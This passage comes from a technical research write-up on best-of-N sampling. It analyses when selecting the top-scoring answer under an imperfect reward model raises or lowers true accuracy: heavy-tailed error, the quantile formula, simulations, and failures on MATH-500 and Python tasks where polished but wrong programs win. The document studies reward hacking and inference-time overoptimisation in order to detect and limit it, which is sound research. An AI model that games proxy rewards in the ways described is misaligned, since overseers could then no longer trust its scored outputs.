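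Accuracy did fall on some problems. With one of the Skywork reward models, accuracy on those problems dropped from 16% at N = 32 to 4% at N = 8,192. Yano and colleagues tried to prevent this by stopping sampling early. Their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores as they come in and treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers, so it needs no answer labels. If the other component is wider, the method stops sampling when N reaches the point where it estimates accuracy will start to fall.

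With that reward model, early stopping raised the final accuracy on the affected problems from 4% to 8%, still half of what it had been at N = 32. Accuracy over all problems was almost unchanged at 37%, but the method generated 28% fewer answers. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, overall accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.0%, with 32% fewer answers. The method can stop too soon when wrong answers have a higher average score and a narrower spread than right ones, because it misclassifies them as right and stops before accuracy would have recovered at larger N. Only 1.4% of problems had wrong answers with this pattern of scores.

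## Choosing the best of N answers when true value has a ceiling

If a right answer has a true value of 1 and a wrong one has 0, no answer's true value can exceed 1. A very high score must then be mostly error, whether the error's tail is light or heavy. The error's tail still determines how close selection can get to the ceiling. Gui and colleagues work this out for best-of-N with a formula for the expected true value of the selected answer at every N.

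### The quantile formula

Best-of-N only compares scores with one another, so we can replace each score by its quantile u, the fraction of possible answers to the same prompt that score lower. If scores don't tie, a random answer's quantile is uniform between 0 and 1. All N answers fall below u with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1). Let Q(u) be the expected true value of answers at quantile u. The expected true value of the winner is then

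V_N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues credit this approach to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

The winner's average quantile is N/(N+1), so best-of-N depends mainly on about the top 1/N of scores. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% almost half the time.

For example, suppose that 50% of ordinary answers are right. Among answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of score, 90% are right, but in the top 1% only 40% are. The formula gives these accuracies:

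| N | 1 | 10 | 22 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the winner | 53.5% | 71% | 76% | 58% | 40% |

The fault affects only one answer in a hundred, but it removes most of the benefit of selection at N = 100, and at N = 500 it makes selection worse than picking an answer at random. A test that compared random pairs of answers would hardly detect the fault, because only about 2% of pairs include an answer from the top 1%.

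If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their results at a given N can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true values. When δ is 0.1%, this limit is 1% of the range at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000.

The formula uses only ranks, so stretching or compressing the scale of the scores changes nothing, unlike with the tail estimates discussed earlier.

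### The value of one more answer

An extra answer matters only if it beats the best of the first N. For any quantile u, the chance that the current best is below u and the new answer is above it is u^N (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q that the new answer jumps across gives

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), so whether one more answer helps depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near that quantile.

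Gui and colleagues prove that V_N never has more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, neither does V_N. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_N has at most one peak, so once an extra answer stops raising V_N, no later one will raise it.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that V_N has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too strong. If answers are right only when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, accuracy is 40% at N = 1, rises to 61% at N = 3, falls to about 5% near N = 45 and rises to 63% at N = 1,000. The curve turns twice, although stopping at the first decline would still be reasonable here.

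When there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds it from a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true rewards. They tested it on a proxy that matched the true reward except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When N was about 50 or more, a softened form of best-of-N tuned by HedgeTune gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

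### Three limits

Now suppose that the error is independent of a true value that lies between fixed bounds. Let f be the error's density and h its log-density slope. For a score of t, a true value of v requires an error of t − v, while a true value of 0 requires an error of t. Since h is the rate at which the logarithm of f falls, the likelihood ratio of these two errors is

f(t − v)/f(t) = exp(∫ h(x) dx), with the integral running from t − v to t.

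As t grows, this interval moves out into the tail, but its length stays within the range of possible true values. If h tends to a limit λ, the integral tends to λv. The distribution of V at extreme scores therefore approaches its original distribution reweighted by e^(λv), the same exponential tilting that exponential errors produced earlier. The limit λ has three possible kinds of value:

- **Infinite, as for normal errors.** Any advantage in true value eventually outweighs everything else, so expected true value approaches the best attainable.
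- **A positive constant, as for Laplace errors.** The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential. Expected true value settles on a plateau between the unselected average and the ceiling.
- **Zero, as for Student's t and lognormal errors.** The score stops carrying information about V, and expected true value returns to the unselected average.

V_N has the same limits as N grows, because the winner's score rises without bound. The third outcome is the best-of-N version of the theorem Kwa and colleagues proved for cutoffs. Their theorem requires the tail of true value to be light enough, and a ceiling on true value guarantees that it is.

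The height of the plateau depends on how wide the errors are. Let true value be uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it a variance of 1, and let the error be Laplace. The plateau is at 0.72 if score and true value have a correlation of 0.5, and at 1.50 if the correlation is 0.95, compared with a ceiling of 1.73.

Even when the error has a light tail, V_N can decline before it rises toward its limit. This can happen if the error's slope falls for a while, as it does for the mixture of two normal errors discussed earlier. Efron's theorem rules out such a decline for log-concave errors. Gui and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any error that is not log-concave, one can choose two possible true values such that a higher score sometimes implies a lower expected true value.

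### When answers are simply right or wrong

If V is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the odds that an answer with score t is right are the original odds multiplied by f(t − 1)/f(t). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds given the score = original log-odds + ∫ h(x) dx, with the integral running from t − 1 to t.

The score therefore raises the log-odds by the error's slope, summed over one unit. The sum is t − ½ for a standard normal error. It is 1 at every score above 1 for a Laplace error with rate 1. If the error has a t distribution, the sum rises and then falls back towards zero.

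If half of all answers are right, the chance that an answer with a given score is right is as follows.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error, rate 1 | t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

Accuracy plateaus at a lower level on hard problems. When errors follow a Laplace distribution with rate 1, best-of-N can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e, or about 2.7. If a language model solves a problem one time in ten, best-of-N can therefore raise its accuracy to at most 23%. With errors a third as wide, the odds can rise by a factor of about 20, and accuracy plateaus at 69%.

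Errors are also easier to observe in this case, because a wrong answer has a true value of 0 and its score is therefore its error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the tail function of wrong answers' scores. The plot gets ever steeper if λ is infinite, straightens if λ is a positive constant and flattens if λ is zero. The plot needs many labelled answers, and it shows which of the three applies only if right and wrong answers have the same error distribution.

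### How fast each limit arrives

The winner's score is near the level that one answer in N exceeds. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, that level is about σ√(2 ln N), which grows very slowly with N. For a power-law error with tail exponent ν, it grows roughly as N^(1/ν). Combining these levels with the gain at a given score shows how fast the gain changes as N increases.

| Error | Limit of V_N | Distance from the limit | To halve the distance |
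|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uniform true value | Ceiling | about σ/√(2 ln N) | raise N to the fourth power |
| Exactly exponential upper tail | Plateau | shrinks at least geometrically | at most a fixed number of extra answers |
| Power law with tail exponent ν | Unselected average | about N^(−1/ν) times a constant | multiply N by 2^ν |

If half the answers are right and the proxy score has a standard normal error, the highest-scoring answer is wrong about 6% of the time at N = 100 and about 0.5% of the time at N = 1,000,000. This rate falls more slowly than any negative power of N. If the error is instead Laplace with rate 1, accuracy is within 0.02 percentage points of its plateau by N = 20, so drawing thousands of answers would barely improve it.

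When the error follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, accuracy peaks at about N = 11. It then falls to 66% at N = 100, 58% at 1,000, 54% at 10,000 and 52% at 100,000.

The last row of the table shows why a heavy tail can look harmless. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has tail exponent ν. For ν = 2.5, the factor N^(−1/ν) has fallen to 0.08 by N = 512, and most of the return to the average has already happened. For ν = 30, the factor is still 0.81, and halving it would require multiplying N by about a billion.

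The peak also comes later when ν is large, because the slope of a t error starts to fall only at √ν times its scale, and expected true value starts to decline at about that score. If the range of true values is small compared with the errors, V_N peaks at an N near one over the probability that a standard t variable exceeds √ν. Gui and colleagues calculate this N as about 4, 11 and 26 for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. For 30 degrees of freedom the same rule gives roughly 300,000, so an experiment that stopped at N = 512 would show true value still rising.

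Rare faults can go unnoticed in the same way. If a power-law error replaces a normal one in 1 case in 10,000, expected true value at N = 100 changes by at most 1% of the range of true values. But as N keeps growing, expected true value must eventually return to the average. A curve that rises up to some N is therefore no evidence of what happens at much larger N.

### 162 simulated cases

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions with three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. The errors were normal, Laplace, six t distributions with different degrees of freedom, and one proportional to true value. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and counted a decline only if it was statistically clear by N = 512.

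With the uniform true value, the results were:

| Error | Result up to N = 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout at all six correlations |
| Laplace | No clear decline at any correlation |
| t with 30 degrees of freedom | Rose throughout at all six correlations |
| t with 10 degrees of freedom | At the transition, with no clear decline |
| t with 6, 4, 3 or 2.5 degrees of freedom | Clear decline at all six correlations |

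Five of the six Laplace curves appeared to peak before N = 512. These peaks must be sampling noise, because Laplace error is log-concave, so the true curve cannot fall.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95, and the loss by N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the loss was only 0.02, which would hardly matter in practice.

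Clear declines were somewhat more common with right-or-wrong values (28 of 54 cases) than with uniform values (24), and less common with normal values (17). Normal values have no ceiling, so exceptionally good candidates can outscore those with large errors up to a larger N, although the heavy-tailed errors must still determine the choice once N is large enough.

### A failure on mathematics problems

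Gui and colleagues then tested real reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. That made 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input.

Only one of the 16 showed a statistically clear decline. When the Tulu-3 reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points.

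Gui and colleagues describe the top of the ranking by its tail excess, which is the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all answers to the same prompts. For the top 1% of Tulu's scores, the tail excess was 5.4 points with the question and −3.1 points without it.

Two controls by Gui and colleagues count against the missing question as the cause. The answer-only test had also put the answer in place of the user's message, so the first control restored the usual format and replaced the question with a fixed note that it had been omitted. The second paired each answer with the wrong question.

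| What Tulu received | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Loss by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not clear |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not clear |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points, not clear |

The reward model remained useful in the usual format, even without the question. The unusual format may therefore have contributed much of the failure, though the tests don't isolate its effect. In the answer-only test, the answers Tulu scored highest were shorter than the others, so it wasn't simply rewarding length. They were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

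This failure also occurred outside the extreme tail. Best-of-N peaks where Q turns down, so a peak at N = 3 or 4 means this happens near the 75th percentile of scores.

### Failures on code

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models from 2024. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of the five tasks, making 65 pairs, and computed the tail excess for each pair from the top 4 of the 32 answers.

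It was negative in six pairs, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
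| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Four of these reward models ranked correct programs above incorrect ones less than half the time. Their errors extended well beyond the tail, and selecting programs with them made results worse from the start. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall.

Wrong programs with top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include documentation. But these comparisons don't show what caused the high scores.

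The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had a positive excess for some language models and a negative one for others. An N that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

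### Capping N in advance

Gui and colleagues tested whether they could use one half of the data to choose N for the other half. They split the prompts for each pair into halves. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they used the N that worked best there as a cap in the other half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

On the six bad pairs, capping N raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The average gain across all 65 pairs was only 0.85 points, because most pairs needed no cap. A softened best-of-N, tuned on the same data, gained 9.2 points on the six bad pairs and 0.68 points across all 65. For the four reward models whose best N was 1, capping N means ignoring the reward model and taking a random answer.

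The exercise produced 130 tests, two for each pair, and in nine of them the cap gave a statistically clear gain. Gui and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which tests those would be. They measured each method by its AUC (0.5 for random guessing), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test with a gain as riskier than a randomly chosen test without one.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
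|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and rank accuracy were too close to separate, which is unsurprising because the reward models with bad tails also ranked badly overall. The two measures can differ, as they did in the simulations where the worst items had the widest errors. Tail excess has the advantage of showing which values of N are at risk.

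The spread of the scores did not help. This fits the earlier point that the tail of a reward model's scores does not show whether its top answers are right, although the evidence comes from only nine positive cases.

### What a decline reveals about its cause

Best-of-N depends on the reward model only through Q, so any two kinds of error with the same Q produce the same accuracy curve. A heavy-tailed error independent of true value can make accuracy rise and then fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that normal scores with a wider spread among wrong answers can do the same. A decline in accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is heavy tails or dependence between error and true value.

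A decline below the unselected average is more informative. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its technical follow-up explain that if error is independent of true value, selection is never worse on average than a random choice. The top answers to a prompt are the ones above a cutoff, so a clearly negative tail excess is also evidence that error depends on true value.

By this test, dependence played a part in the clearest failures above. The 95% interval for Tulu's tail excess without the question was −4.8 to −1.3 points. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron did clearly worse at N = 32 than a random choice. Eurus is harder to classify because its tail excess becomes slightly positive with the top 8 answers instead of the top 4. Heavy tails may also have contributed to any of these cases.

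When a decline in true value stays above the average, one has to examine right and wrong answers separately. If the errors are independent, the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift, so a difference in spread or shape would indicate dependence. If the distributions match apart from the shift, the wrong answers' scores show how heavy the tail of the errors is, as far out as the sample reaches.

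### A bound on the score, not on true value

The bound on best-of-N in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers scores Z whose tails satisfy

P(|Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some positive constants K and θ. Normal tails have θ = 2 and exponential tails have θ = 1. With θ below 1 the condition allows some heavy tails, but not lognormal or power-law ones, which fall too slowly for any positive θ.

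For this class, the expected proxy score of the winner grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ), up to a constant. This is partly because best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, since the answer must appear among the N draws. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit, so with a heavy-tailed score it can concentrate on very rare answers and raise the average score without bound while the penalty stays small.

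Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but they mean only that the proxy score is bounded. Their bound does not involve true value, which can return to its average without selection while the proxy score stays well within the bound.

For example, suppose half of all answers are right and the error is independent, with P(X > t) = exp(−√t). This is a heavy tail with θ = ½, so the winner's score grows no faster than about (ln N)². The slope of the error's log-density tends to zero, so the score eventually carries no information about which answers are right. The winner is right about 52% of the time at N = 1,000 and about 51% at N = 1,000,000, compared with 50% for a random answer.
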